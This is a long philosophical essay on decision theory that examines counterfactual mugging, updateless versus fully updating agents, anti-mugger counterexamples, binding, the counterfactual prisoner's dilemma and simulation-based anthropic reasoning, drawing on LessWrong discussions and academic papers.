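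### Why choosing a policy isn't enough

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that even if a full updater chooses a policy, it must also stop conditioning on what it has observed to get the planner's answer. The dispute is often described as one between choosing acts and choosing policies, which leaves out this second requirement.

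A causal graph represents a situation as variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. A *mechanised* causal graph adds a second variable for each original one, representing the mechanism that determines how the original responds to its causes. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as the agent's policy when the problem has only one decision. An arrow can then run from the policy to a predictor's forecast without passing through the decision.

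One example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it predicts that you will take only that box when you see it full. A causal decision theorist who sees the box full takes both boxes, because their decision has no effect on the prediction. They also take both boxes if they choose a policy while conditioning on seeing the box full, because the contents then don't change with the policy. Their choice affects whether the box is full only if they choose a policy without conditioning on seeing it full.

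With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents who take both boxes when they see the money expect $11,000, while agents who take only the full box expect $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues consider six decision theories. The three that condition on observations when choosing an act take both boxes here, while the three that choose a policy without conditioning take only the full one.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent who chooses a policy after conditioning on tails refuses to pay for a slightly different reason. Seeing tails doesn't reveal Omega's prediction, which still depends on the agent's policy. But the prediction affects the agent's winnings only on heads, which now has probability zero. The policy of paying is therefore worth −$100, the same as the act of paying.

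It also isn't enough for an agent to stop conditioning if it still chooses single acts. In the original button example, such an agent would compare $3.75 for pressing red with $1.25 for pressing green, and would press red even when the sign named green. In counterfactual mugging, such a causal decision theorist would treat Omega's prediction as unaffected by its act, so it would see only a half chance of losing $100 and refuse to pay.

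| What the agent chooses | Does it condition? | When the sign names green | When Omega asks for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act | Yes | Presses green | Refuses |
| A policy | Yes | Presses green | Refuses |
| An act | No | Presses red | Refuses |
| A policy | No | Presses green | Pays |

MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions would behave differently if it chose a policy instead of an act. They also point out that not conditioning can matter only if the agent must choose how to respond to different observations. If only one observation is possible, the sum in the proof has only one bracket, and there is no other branch that could affect the choice.

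In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is part of the graph from the start, and the agent observes only what is in the box. Each of the six theories conditions on either everything the agent has observed or none of it, so none of them describes an agent that conditions on Omega's presence but not on the coin's result.

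## Does the usual case for paying rest on selective updating?

Nesov answers the dilemma by saying that the agent never updates on Omega's presence. That presence is stipulated as part of the thought experiment's setting, just as the rules of chess are part of a chess problem. On this view, the agent learns only how the coin landed, so it isn't accepting one piece of news and ignoring another.

### Omega as part of the setting

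Nesov gave this reply in the thread under *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?* He wrote that thought experiments test particular features of decision theories, rather than being natural questions about how useful a theory is. Counterfactual mugging tests whether a theory gives weight to an outcome that the agent knows didn't happen. The test needs only a coin and a prize that depends on the coin landing the other way, and adding other beings makes the result harder to interpret. Nesov added that if a realistic prior turned out to favour anti-muggers, we would just need to change the thought experiment.

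He described two ways to keep other beings out. You can stipulate that the agent believes in nothing but Omega's game, or imagine an agent that cares only about the worlds in the game. Indifference affects the choice in the same way as disbelief. If the agent in the 2020 example didn't care what happened in the anti-mugger's world, that world would add the same amount to the value of both policies, and paying would be better by $2,475.

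A participant in the 2020 discussion pointed out that causal and evidential decision theorists depend on their priors too. When we test those theories, we don't ask what happens if a refrigerator falls from the sky onto the apparatus. The participant compared an outside influence on an updateless agent to a funding agency that will pay for an experiment only if the results are politically acceptable, and the people taking part know this. Either could happen, but the participant thought it unreasonable to include either in the model.

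The comparison also shows that leaving out the anti-mugger is a bigger assumption for an agent that plans from its prior than leaving out the falling refrigerator is for a full updater. The updater can look up, see that no refrigerator is falling, and then ignore that possibility. The planner can't dismiss the anti-mugger by seeing that it isn't there, just as looking around the laboratory doesn't remove the agency's influence, which works through what people expect the agency to do.

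### Do anti-muggers prove too much?

Nesov first objected that the 2020 example proves too much. If we may invent a being that rewards refusal, we may also invent one that pays $50,000 to agents who would pay Omega. We could do the same in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One invented being could reward defecting and another could reward cooperating. We could then force any verdict in any problem, and the standard thought experiments would be useless for studying a theory like UDT. Nesov concluded that it is reasonable not to allow such beings.

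The trick also works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of one half to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and one half to a being that pays $2 million to anyone who would take both boxes in that problem. Taking only the closed box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. Taking both is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $1,000,500. An agent that plans from this prior therefore takes both boxes. If the being instead paid anyone who would take only the closed box, the agent would take only that box.

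But an objection can apply to many problems and still be correct. If an agent plans from its prior, its choice depends on everything in that prior. One reader of the 2020 example accepted this and agreed that UDT might do almost anything in a given situation. The reader still thought it most useful to ask what UDT does if nothing else in the prior interferes, as long as we remember that something might. The reader also noted that interference becomes more likely as the problem becomes less probable. If you have a one in a million chance of meeting Omega, your policy of paying is worth only half a cent in advance, so even a small effect elsewhere in the prior can outweigh it.

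The contributor who wrote the example gave a different answer: in other problems a strange god is an intrusion we can ignore, but in counterfactual mugging a commitment to pay is itself a bet on a strange god. Nesov replied that this treats not committing as a safe default, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility compares the two policies and takes the better one.

Nesov is right about defaults, but Newcomb's problem does differ from counterfactual mugging. In Newcomb's problem, after updating on everything you have seen, you know about the predictor but not what is in the closed box, and an evidential decision theorist will still take only that box. You can therefore exclude other beings by ordinary updating, without ignoring anything you know. You can't do this in counterfactual mugging because, as Nesov wrote, the agent never knows about the game without also knowing about the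 coin.

### Two claims about paying

People who write that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging could mean either of two claims. The *narrow claim* is that an agent should pay if its prior contains only Omega's game. The *broad claim* is that an agent that meets Omega should pay even if its prior also contained many other beings it might have met and many worlds with no such beings.

Nesov's reply supports the narrow claim. An agent whose prior contains only the game has nothing to update on when Omega appears, and if it plans from that prior, it pays. A full updater would refuse even with this prior, so it rejects the narrow claim too, but it does so because it objects to planning from a prior, which is a separate issue from selective updating.

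The reply doesn't support the broad claim, because an agent with a broad prior has to count every world in it, and a stipulation about the story doesn't tell the agent what the other worlds contain. When a reader of *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?* drew the distinction, its author accepted it immediately, but was surprised that so many people said that UDT pays without stating the assumption.

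In a 2010 discussion on LessWrong, a critic of the usual treatment tried to treat the whole setting, including the missing assumption, as evidence that you receive. In one scenario, Omega appears, proves that it is honest and that there is no anti-mugger, and asks for $100. In another, the anti-mugger appears, proves that there is no Omega, and pays you according to what you would have done in the first scenario. An agent that would accept Omega's proof and pay gets nothing from the anti-mugger.

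A defender of the usual treatment replied that Omega would have to convince you that the anti-mugger *couldn't* exist, meaning that it has no significant weight in any of the worlds you consider possible. The critic took this to mean that Omega must prove that your prior made the anti-mugger less likely than Omega all along, and called this "a very tall order". Evidence about the actual world isn't enough, because the planner already accepts that the actual world has no anti-mugger and counts the anti-mugger anyway.

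A backstory doesn't help much either. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* suggested making Omega "a known feature of the environment" with a long record of keeping such promises. Before the toss, you would then believe in Omega and be unsure about the coin. But you would have learned about Omega from its record, and an agent that plans from its original prior doesn't reweight worlds based on what it learns. You might also have had time to sign a contract, which Nesov's version rules out.

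The critic in the 2010 discussion reported that Nesov had admitted he didn't know what he would do if he met Omega in real life, because we don't know whether Omegas outnumber anti-muggers. This is consistent with Nesov's calculation in favour of paying, because the calculation concerns the narrow claim and the admission concerns the broad one.

### When is it harmless to leave worlds out?

We can sometimes get from the narrow claim to the broad one by checking the worlds that the story omits. Building Omega into the prior is harmless if your payoff in each of those worlds doesn't depend on how you would respond to "Omega, tails".

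To see why, let D(*w*) be your utility in world *w* if your policy is to pay Omega, minus your utility there if your policy is to refuse. Under the original prior, the advantage of paying is

V(pay) − V(refuse) = Σ P(*w*) · D(*w*)

Suppose we keep only the worlds in which Omega's game takes place. If D(*w*) is zero in every other world, those worlds add nothing to the sum. The advantage of paying under the original prior then equals the probability of the game times the advantage under the intermediate prior. Since that probability is positive, the same policy is better under both priors.

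The table applies the test to four worlds that we might leave out, with made-up sums for the first two:

| World left out | Payoff if you would pay Omega | Payoff if you would refuse | Harmless to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year at work | $50,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| A philanthropist gives money to everyone | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| The anti-mugger | $0 | $10,000 | Not guaranteed |
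| Omega's coin lands heads | $10,000 | $0 | Not guaranteed |

Ordinary worlds can be left out without changing which policy is better, however many there are. If they make up all but a millionth of your prior, removing them raises the advantage of paying from half a cent to $4,950, but paying is the better policy either way. The philanthropist can be left out too, because you get the gift, whatever its size, under either policy.

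The anti-mugger's world does not qualify for inclusion. Under the original weights in the 2020 example, paying is $2,525 worse than refusing if that world is included, but $2,475 better if it is left out.

A world without a rival predictor can also fail the test. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a prior that gives you a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value full updating for its own sake and reward you if your policy agrees with it. A full updater refuses to pay Omega, so the lizards' reward depends on whether you would pay Omega on Earth. If you are certain to face Omega's game on Earth, a lizard reward of more than $4,950 makes refusing the better policy.

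In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a reader asked whether other theories have the same trouble, since a Bayesian might never eat apples if its prior gives a high probability to a god who will reward it after death for abstaining. Demski answered that UDT has both this problem and the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to handle. The test helps separate the two problems. The god's reward depends on apples and not on Omega, so it is harmless to leave out when deciding whether to pay. When deciding whether to eat an apple, a full updater has to consider the god as much as a planner does, because it has seen nothing to rule the god out. But an agent on Earth can see that it isn't in Lizard World, so only a planner still counts that possibility.

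A world that fails the test doesn't always change the answer. If the anti-mugger has a probability of 0.01 and each result of Omega's coin toss has a probability of 0.495, paying has an expected value of $4,900.50 and refusing has an expected value of $100. Leaving out the anti-mugger then gives the right policy, but we know this only because we calculated these values with the anti-mugger included.

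The last row of the table concerns the coin. Conditioning on tails leaves out the heads case, where your payoff depends on how you would respond to tails. If nothing else in the prior depends on that response, conditioning on tails changes which policy is best, while conditioning on Omega's presence can't. This difference is real, but it matters only to someone who already judges policies by the original prior. For that person, the intermediate prior is a shortcut to the original prior's answer, and it gives the wrong answer when the 0.5 anti-mugger is present.

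### Who puts the coin back?

Turning a story into a prior takes more work than it seems, as Demski discusses in a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. He writes that we can take the description of Newcomb's problem at face value and put probabilities on it. In counterfactual mugging, however, Omega tells you that the coin landed tails, yet the modeller writes down a prior in which heads and tails are equally likely. Demski calls this step "extrapolating" the problem into a sensible prior, and he thinks it deserves study in its own right.

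Omega tells you about both its game and the coin. The modeller, rather than the agent, treats these two facts differently, by giving the game a probability of 1 and putting the coin back to one half. Nesov's instruction to take your point of view from before the toss doesn't justify this, since you hadn't heard of the game then. We could suppose instead that the agent came into existence after the toss with the game already in its prior, but Nesov addresses his readers as "you", and they didn't come into existence that way.

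Demski proposes stating the prior as part of the problem from the start. A modeller who does this and defends only the narrow claim is being consistent, since every problem leaves out most of the world and its author may choose what to include. The mistake is to work out the answer for a prior that contains only Omega's game, and then tell someone with a broad prior to pay without checking the worlds left out. Demski identifies the missing assumption as the claim that nothing else in the agent's prior would sway its decision, which he doesn't find very plausible for UDT.

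Nesov came close to the same division of responsibility in 2020. He conceded that an updateless agent tries to retract all its knowledge, and he kept Omega in the problem to make it tractable. He added that the agent should likewise commit to refusing Omega, but only where an anti-mugger is known to operate.

A modeller can reasonably leave something out of a problem to keep it tractable, but tractability is a poor reason for an agent to ignore something worth $5,000 when it decides. Similarly, "known to be there" makes sense as an instruction to a modeller, who can read it as "written into the problem". An agent that has retracted all its knowledge can't use what it knows about who is there to choose its policy.

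The charge of inconsistency therefore applies to an agent that starts with a broad prior, becomes certain of Omega when Omega appears, and then chooses as if it didn't know how the coin had landed. This agent, rather than a modeller, has decided to treat Omega as part of the setting but not the coin's result. The charge doesn't apply to an agent that was always certain of Omega, or to one that follows the best policy under a broad prior, whether that policy is to pay or to refuse.

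## What does an agent that updates on everything do, and what does it lose?

The simplest way to treat Omega's presence and the coin's result alike is to accept both as known. Once Omega reports that the coin landed tails, an agent that does this is certain of the result. In Nesov's story, paying the $100 would then gain the agent nothing, so it refuses.

A full updater can ignore the anti-mugger, a predictor who rewards agents that would refuse to pay, because meeting Omega rules it out, however probable it was under the original prior. The updater therefore never has to work out whether such predictors are more common than those who reward payers. It would have to consider a being that might still reward or punish it after tails, but Nesov stipulates that nothing else in the world depends on the agent's answer.

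### Why causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* in a form that covers both theories:

EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) · *u*(*w*)

The sum runs over the possible worlds *w*, and *u*(*w*) is the utility of each. The term cr(*w* : *a*) is a placeholder for the probability of *w* given the act *a*. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, while causal decision theorists use the probability of *w* *imaged* on *a*. Roughly, imaging moves the probability of each world where you don't do the act to the most similar world where you do.

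The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem. Conditional on your taking only the closed box, the box probably contains the million. Imaging on the same act doesn't change the probability that the million is there, because the most similar world in which you take only the closed box is one where the predictor filled it the same way.

When Omega asks for $100, both theories start from probabilities that already include the news of tails. Conditioning can't raise heads from a probability of zero. Imaging doesn't raise it either, because the world most like this one in which you pay is also a world where the coin landed tails. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing on both theories, and LessWrong's reference entry lists both as refusing. (An agent that suspects it is a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction isn't certain of tails, so it might pay.)

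### What refusing costs

Suppose you know about Omega's game but the coin has not landed. You are a full updater, so you know that you will refuse if Omega asks you to pay, and you expect to win nothing. If you could bind yourself to pay, you would expect to win $4,950. You would therefore pay up to $4,950 for a contract or device that made you pay Omega on tails. You would pay as much to have Omega take your answer before you see the coin, since you would say yes then.

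Once the coin has landed tails, you would pay up to $100 to get out of the contract. So the contract has to be impossible to escape, because if Omega foresaw you buying your way out, it would give you nothing on heads.

For a causal decision theorist, the value of the contract also depends on when Omega makes its prediction. If you sign first, signing affects what Omega predicts. But if Omega made its prediction before you were born, a causal decision theorist thinks signing can't change the chance of winning $10,000 and only adds a half chance of losing $100, so they wouldn't take the contract even for free. An evidential decision theorist would still pay up to $4,950 for it, because signing is good evidence that Omega predicted payment.

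The figure of $4,950 also assumes that you were certain of Omega's game before the toss. With other beliefs the contract has other values (the table assumes that the predictors act after you sign):

| What you believed before meeting anyone | Value of binding yourself to pay Omega |
|---|---|
| Omega's game is certain | $4,950 |
| Omega's game has a chance of one in a million, and nothing else depends on your answer | about half a cent |
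| The 2020 example, with an anti-mugger at 0.5 | −$2,525 |
| The same, but the rival pays $10,000 to people who would pay Omega | $7,475 |

Nesov's agent hears about the game and the toss together, so it is never in the first row's position and never expects refusing to cost it $4,950. A full updater would refuse in both the third row, where refusing costs nothing, and the last row, where it costs $7,475 on average.

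The loss also shows up when an agent chooses a decision rule for the future. Meacham takes up a question from Brian Skyrms about when a rule is *self-recommending*, meaning that an agent using the rule to choose among rules would choose that one. A rule can fail this test without being flawed, because the agent expects to forget something, to change its tastes, or to be too weak-willed to follow the rule. Meacham sets these cases aside. None of them applies to a full updater waiting for Omega's coin to land, yet its rule still fails the test, because it would rather follow a rule that requires paying.

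### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

A refuser can reply that the $4,950 is imaginary. The coin landed tails, so the prize for heads was never available, and the refuser is $100 richer than anyone who paid. Chris Leong asked why anyone should pay Omega given this objection. GreaterWrong (2019), a mirror of LessWrong, dates the question to 17 December. Leong and another contributor, cousin_it, independently came up with a game in which the refuser loses real money.

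In the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on tails. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on heads. Omega is a perfect predictor, so your winnings depend on your policy:

| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
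| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |

If you hear heads, you might reason that what you would have done on tails is already settled, so refusing simply saves you $100. But you would have reasoned the same way on tails, so Omega gives you nothing. People who always pay end up $9,900 ahead of people who always refuse, however the coin lands. cousin_it couldn't think of a situation in which the refuser was certain to do better, and took this as a sign that the payer is more rational. According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site linked to LessWrong, the game suggests that considering only your own branch is a mistake.

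*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, a later version by Leong, lowers the price and raises the stakes. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have done on the other result, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything and asks you for $1. If it predicted that you would have refused, it does you a million dollars' worth of damage. Leong was challenging the assumption that once you have made an observation, you stop caring about the worlds where it went differently. Ghirardato needed an axiom of this kind to derive full updating, and Scott Garrabrant, who devised the card game, thinks that every argument for maximising expected utility depends on it.

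One reader of *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* said they would refuse, because the self that saw the other side of the coin doesn't exist and nobody would ever be punished. Another replied that Omega's prediction is a fact about the real world, and that the refuser could easily foresee it. The first reader mistakenly treated the damage as hypothetical, but it is real damage triggered by hypothetical behaviour.

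But you can avoid the damage without giving up full updating. Your answer on heads is good evidence of how you would have answered on tails, since the same way of thinking produces both. Let *c* be the probability that the two answers match. In the original version, the evidential expected value after heads is $10,000*c* − $100 for paying and $10,000(1 − *c*) for refusing. Paying is worth more when *c* exceeds 0.505, or just 0.5000005 in the refined version. An evidential decision theorist can therefore be certain of heads, care only about what happens after heads, and still pay.

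A commenter made this objection to Leong, arguing that paying in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma benefits your actual self, whereas paying in counterfactual mugging benefits only a self who saw heads and doesn't exist. Leong agreed that paying in one game doesn't commit you to paying in the other. He still thought the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma refuted the principle that whatever you know before deciding must be true in every possibility you compare. The commenter answered that the principle needs to distinguish facts that don't depend on your decision, such as how the coin landed, from facts that might, such as Omega's prediction. Leong conceded that he had to assume the two answers are independent to get from his principle to refusal.

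He proposed to weaken the link between them by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, but this doesn't weaken it enough. As the commenter had pointed out, two copies of one agent would still expect to act alike in rooms with different-coloured walls, and when the prize is $10,000, the difference between a $100 fee and a $200 fee hardly matters more than the colour of a wall. On tails you would now need *c* to exceed 0.51. To break the link, we would have to suppose that, whatever you do now, you already know how you would answer if the coin had landed the other way.

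Causal decision theorists still refuse in both versions because their answer has no effect on the prediction. They end up with nothing or with a million dollars of damage, but they already accept a similar loss in Newcomb's problem. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is therefore a problem for causal decision theory, but not for full updating itself.

LessWrong's entry also draws a distinction that limits what we can infer from the game. In an *all-upside* case, ignoring what you have learned when you choose a policy leaves you better off in your actual situation. In a *mixed-upside* case, the benefit may go to other possible versions of you. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, and an agent that refuses to pay Nesov's Omega can keep refusing even after it learns to pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

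### Betting on the coin

cousin_it had another argument, which applies to counterfactual mugging itself. Suppose that before the toss you can bet on Omega's coin at even odds. A refuser who makes no bet ends up with nothing on either result. A payer bets $5,050 on tails:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Side bet | −$5,050 | +$5,050 |
| Total | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |

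The payer is now $4,950 ahead whichever way the coin lands. If the refuser bets *X* dollars on heads, the payer can keep that lead on both results by betting *X* − 5,050 dollars on heads, where a negative amount means a bet on tails. The refuser can never get ahead of the payer on both results, because a bet at even odds takes from one result what it adds to the other. Whatever they bet, the refuser's two totals add up to zero and the payer's add up to $9,900.

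With the side bet, the case for paying doesn't depend on a taste for gambling. The usual calculation values a 50% chance of $10,000 at $5,000, and a cautious person might value it at less. The side bet removes the risk, so the payer has more money however the coin lands.

Leong doubted that the argument applies to Nesov's version, since nobody tells you about the game before the toss. If you knew enough to place the bet, you could also commit yourself to paying. This objection seems right, because by the time Nesov's agent hears about Omega, the coin has landed and nobody will give it even odds. It might have bet on tails for some other reason, but it would keep those winnings whether or not it paid Omega.

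The side-bet argument also depends on the assumption that the predictor is Omega. Suppose you hold the 2020 prior and can bet at fair odds on which predictor exists, as well as on the coin. Omega and the anti-mugger each have a probability of one half, and refusing is worth $10,000 if the predictor is the anti-mugger and nothing if it is Omega. A refuser who stakes $5,000 on Omega at even odds is sure of $5,000, while a payer can guarantee at most $2,475. The same argument now favours refusal, by $2,525 in every possible world. Side bets can turn a policy's higher expected value under a prior into a certain gain, but they give no reason to prefer one prior to another.

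### Is the loss the agent's fault?

A full updater that knew about the game and could bind itself would do as well as anyone. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that losses of this kind are no reason to give up a decision theory. Meacham quotes them as saying that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind", and he calls the underlying idea the *Binding Principle*. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

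In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The value of each piece to her is proportional to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking any single piece never changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so Eve always does better to take the next one. She takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would take a large finite number and stop.

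Counterfactual mugging seems to fit the pattern, but only if binding would prevent the loss. If Omega made its prediction before the agent was born, a causal decision theorist doesn't want to bind itself, so it keeps losing even when it can bind itself. Meacham makes the same point about Newcomb's problem. The Binding Principle therefore excuses evidential decision theorists more often than causal ones.

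It would excuse them in a betting case he takes from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Whichever you hear, backing the Red Sox leaves you $1 better off given that news, so an evidential decision theorist backs them every time and expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal decision theorist ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees and expects to make $7. The evidential decision theorist would pay up to $14 to commit to the Yankees before hearing the predictor.

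Meacham thinks we should reject the Binding Principle. An agent that can bind itself has extra options, so it faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't justify doing badly when binding isn't possible. He compares this to *Death in Damascus*, in which a man knows that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. If the man could toss a coin that Death can't predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving. The usefulness of such a coin doesn't tell us whether a theory gives good advice to someone without one, just as the usefulness of omniscience doesn't excuse a theory that fails everyone who isn't omniscient.

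He accepts a weaker excuse, that it would be unfair to blame a particular decision rule for a bad result if no rule could avoid it without binding the agent in advance. But some rules do avoid it, including one of his own that recommends what the agent would have wanted to bind itself to do. An agent that plans from a prior containing only Omega's game gets the full expected value of $4,950 without binding itself.

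I think Meacham's objection succeeds against the principle as stated, but it doesn't settle how serious the loss is. He says that it is one consideration among many, and that standard decision theory might still be the best we have. Even someone who keeps the Binding Principle can't use it to defend selective updating, because an agent with the 2020 prior would have bound itself to refuse.

Binding yourself isn't always a good idea either. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* gives a two-stage example for causal decision theorists. In the first stage, you face Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box and a closed box. The closed box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box. You can also let a coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. In the second stage, you bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right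 wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

If you make the choices one at a time, you can take the closed box, since leaving an empty box behind costs you nothing, and then bet that the predictor was right, for a total of $125. If you have to choose a whole plan at the start, you can't settle on this one, because once you expect the predictor to have foreseen it, taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong looks better, at $175. The only plan you can stick to is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which gives you $75 on average. Binding yourself to a plan would cost you $50, so Schwarz says you shouldn't do it. Binding yourself before Omega's toss has no such drawback, but the example is a reason not to assume that a rational agent must always act as it would have planned to.

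### Does an earlier standpoint matter?

A refuser could also deny that refusing needs an excuse. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss (2015) defends *time-slice* theories, on which what it is rational for you to think or do now depends only on your present state of mind. She supports them by analogy with ethics. For example, she thinks our view of someone torn between two interpretations of a decision should follow our view of someone torn between values that can't be compared.

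If a time-slice theory is correct, dynamic inconsistency isn't irrational in itself, and a plan you made yesterday binds you today only if you still have reason to follow it. Nesov's agent never made a plan. Someone who defends paying asks it to carry out the plan it would have made if it had known about the game but not how the coin landed, which is a lot to ask when the loss is large. Leong imagined having to give up a hand because your willingness to do so would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way.

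Time-slice theories don't by themselves justify refusing to pay, however. On these theories, your reasons must come from your present state of mind, but that can include views about which policy was best before you had any evidence. An agent that pays because of those views needn't appeal to anything it thought or promised earlier. To justify full updating, a time-slice theorist has to add that you should judge acts by your current probabilities, and payers will dispute that.

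The theorist also has to account for updating itself, because conditioning is usually stated as a rule about how later beliefs should relate to earlier ones. *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell 2025) examines attempts to replace such rules with rules about a single time that produce much the same beliefs over time. One obvious candidate is to believe at each moment whatever your total evidence supports. When you answer Omega, your evidence includes everything Omega has said, so this rule makes you certain of both tails and Omega's game.

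### Do payers really do better?

Critics of refusing often argue that payers end up richer. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says this depends on how you count. He is criticizing functional decision theory (FDT), which is related to UDT. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed FDT and defended it by pointing out how well its followers do. Those followers refuse to give in to blackmail, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that if someone is already blackmailing you, and you can escape ruin by paying $1 once, you should pay, because it is too late to avoid being blackmailed.

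The same two ways of counting apply to Omega's game. Suppose 100 people play and the coin lands heads for half of them. If all 100 are payers, they make $495,000 in total, and if all are refusers, they make nothing. But among the 50 people whom Omega asks for money, each refuser is $100 better off than a payer would be. The totals are the figures to compare when deciding what kind of person to be before the toss, or what kind of agent to build, while the $100 difference is what you gain by refusing once Omega has asked.

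Schwarz adds that even the engineer's answer depends on the environment. If someone were punishing the followers of a particular theory, it would be unwise to build an agent that follows it. A commenter replied, correctly, that no decision theory can protect its followers from that. But the anti-mugger is harder to dismiss, because it responds only to what you would do if you met Omega, whichever theory you follow.

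The same commenter objected that with perfect predictors, some of the situations in which Schwarz thinks his side does better could never arise. For example, someone who would take both transparent boxes never finds the million in front of them. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who are sometimes wrong. He wouldn't need this answer in counterfactual mugging, because Omega asks refusers for money as often as it asks payers. Even with a perfect predictor, half of all refusers are asked for money, and they do better by refusing.

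He would have a harder time with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where refusers never end up richer, whichever way the coin lands. He could only argue that someone who has already heard the result, and whose prize is already settled, has $100 more if they refuse. Causal decision theorists make the same kind of argument about Newcomb's problem, and it won't convince anyone who finds it unconvincing there.

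In reply to comments, Schwarz proposed a different test, which asks which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He admitted that he couldn't prove this test was better. The test favours full updating from the start, because it takes the agent's situation as given and compares only what the agent can do next. Counting the winnings from before the toss favours planning in the same way. Someone who wants to pay Omega under the 2020 prior can't appeal to either test.

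## Can an agent update on everything and still follow the best plan?

A full updater refuses to pay Omega because it is certain the coin landed tails. Whether it should be certain depends on how Omega makes its predictions. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega predicts what you would have done on tails by running a perfect copy of you. It tells the copy "tails, please give me $100" and sees whether it pays. The copy has your memories and hears the same speech you would hear. So if you are hearing that speech now, you might be the copy, in which case the coin landed heads.

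Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that a simulation like this wouldn't serve its purpose if we knew whether we were in it. Decision theories then become "more updateless", because the agent has to reason without knowing its position in the thought experiment. The agent still uses everything it has learned. It knows that it heard the word "tails", but it doesn't know that the coin landed tails.

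### One copy for each prediction

Suppose Omega runs one copy on heads and none on tails, and the copy cares about the money that the original receives. When you hear the speech, you could be in either of two positions, and you give them equal probability:

| Who you might be | Probability | If you pay | If you refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real agent, after tails | 0.5 | −$100 | $0 |
| Omega's copy, after heads | 0.5 | +$10,000 for the original | $0 |

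Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because if you are the copy, paying causes Omega to hand over the prize. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, apply the same calculation to Newcomb's problem. If you are equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation, taking only the closed box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even for a causal decision theorist.

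This doesn't fit easily with Nesov's story, in which Omega is honest, because the copy is told that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. Omega could still be honest with every real person, but then you can rely on its word only if you already know that you are real. If Omega wouldn't mislead even a copy, it must predict in some other way, and you can again be certain that the coin landed tails.

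### The anti-mugger's copy

The anti-mugger also needs to know what you would do if Omega asked you for $100. If it finds out by running a copy, that copy hears Omega's speech too, in a world where there is no Omega. Hearing from Omega therefore doesn't prove that Omega exists. With the probabilities of the 2020 example, you could be in any of three positions:

| Who you might be | Probability | If you pay | If you refuse |
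|---|---|---|---|
| The real agent, after tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Omega's copy, after heads | 0.25 | +$10,000 for the original | $0 |
| The anti-mugger's copy | 0.5 | $0 | +$10,000 for the original |

Paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000, the same as under the original prior. The agent refuses, as the best plan prescribes.

*Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?* asked why an agent that updates on Omega wouldn't also update on the coin. This agent updates on both announcements, but it remains unsure about the coin and equally unsure about which predictor exists, because somebody hears the whole speech in each of the three worlds.

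### What if a predictor doesn't run copies?

Paying can be the better choice even if you aren't sure that Omega predicts by simulation. Let *s* be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise it studies your brain without running anything that hears the speech. Hearing the speech then rules out only the worlds where the coin landed heads and Omega ran no copy. Tails keeps its weight of 0.5, and being Omega's copy has weight 0.5*s*. Paying is better if 0.5*s* × $10,000 is more than 0.5 × $100, which is true when *s* is above 1%.

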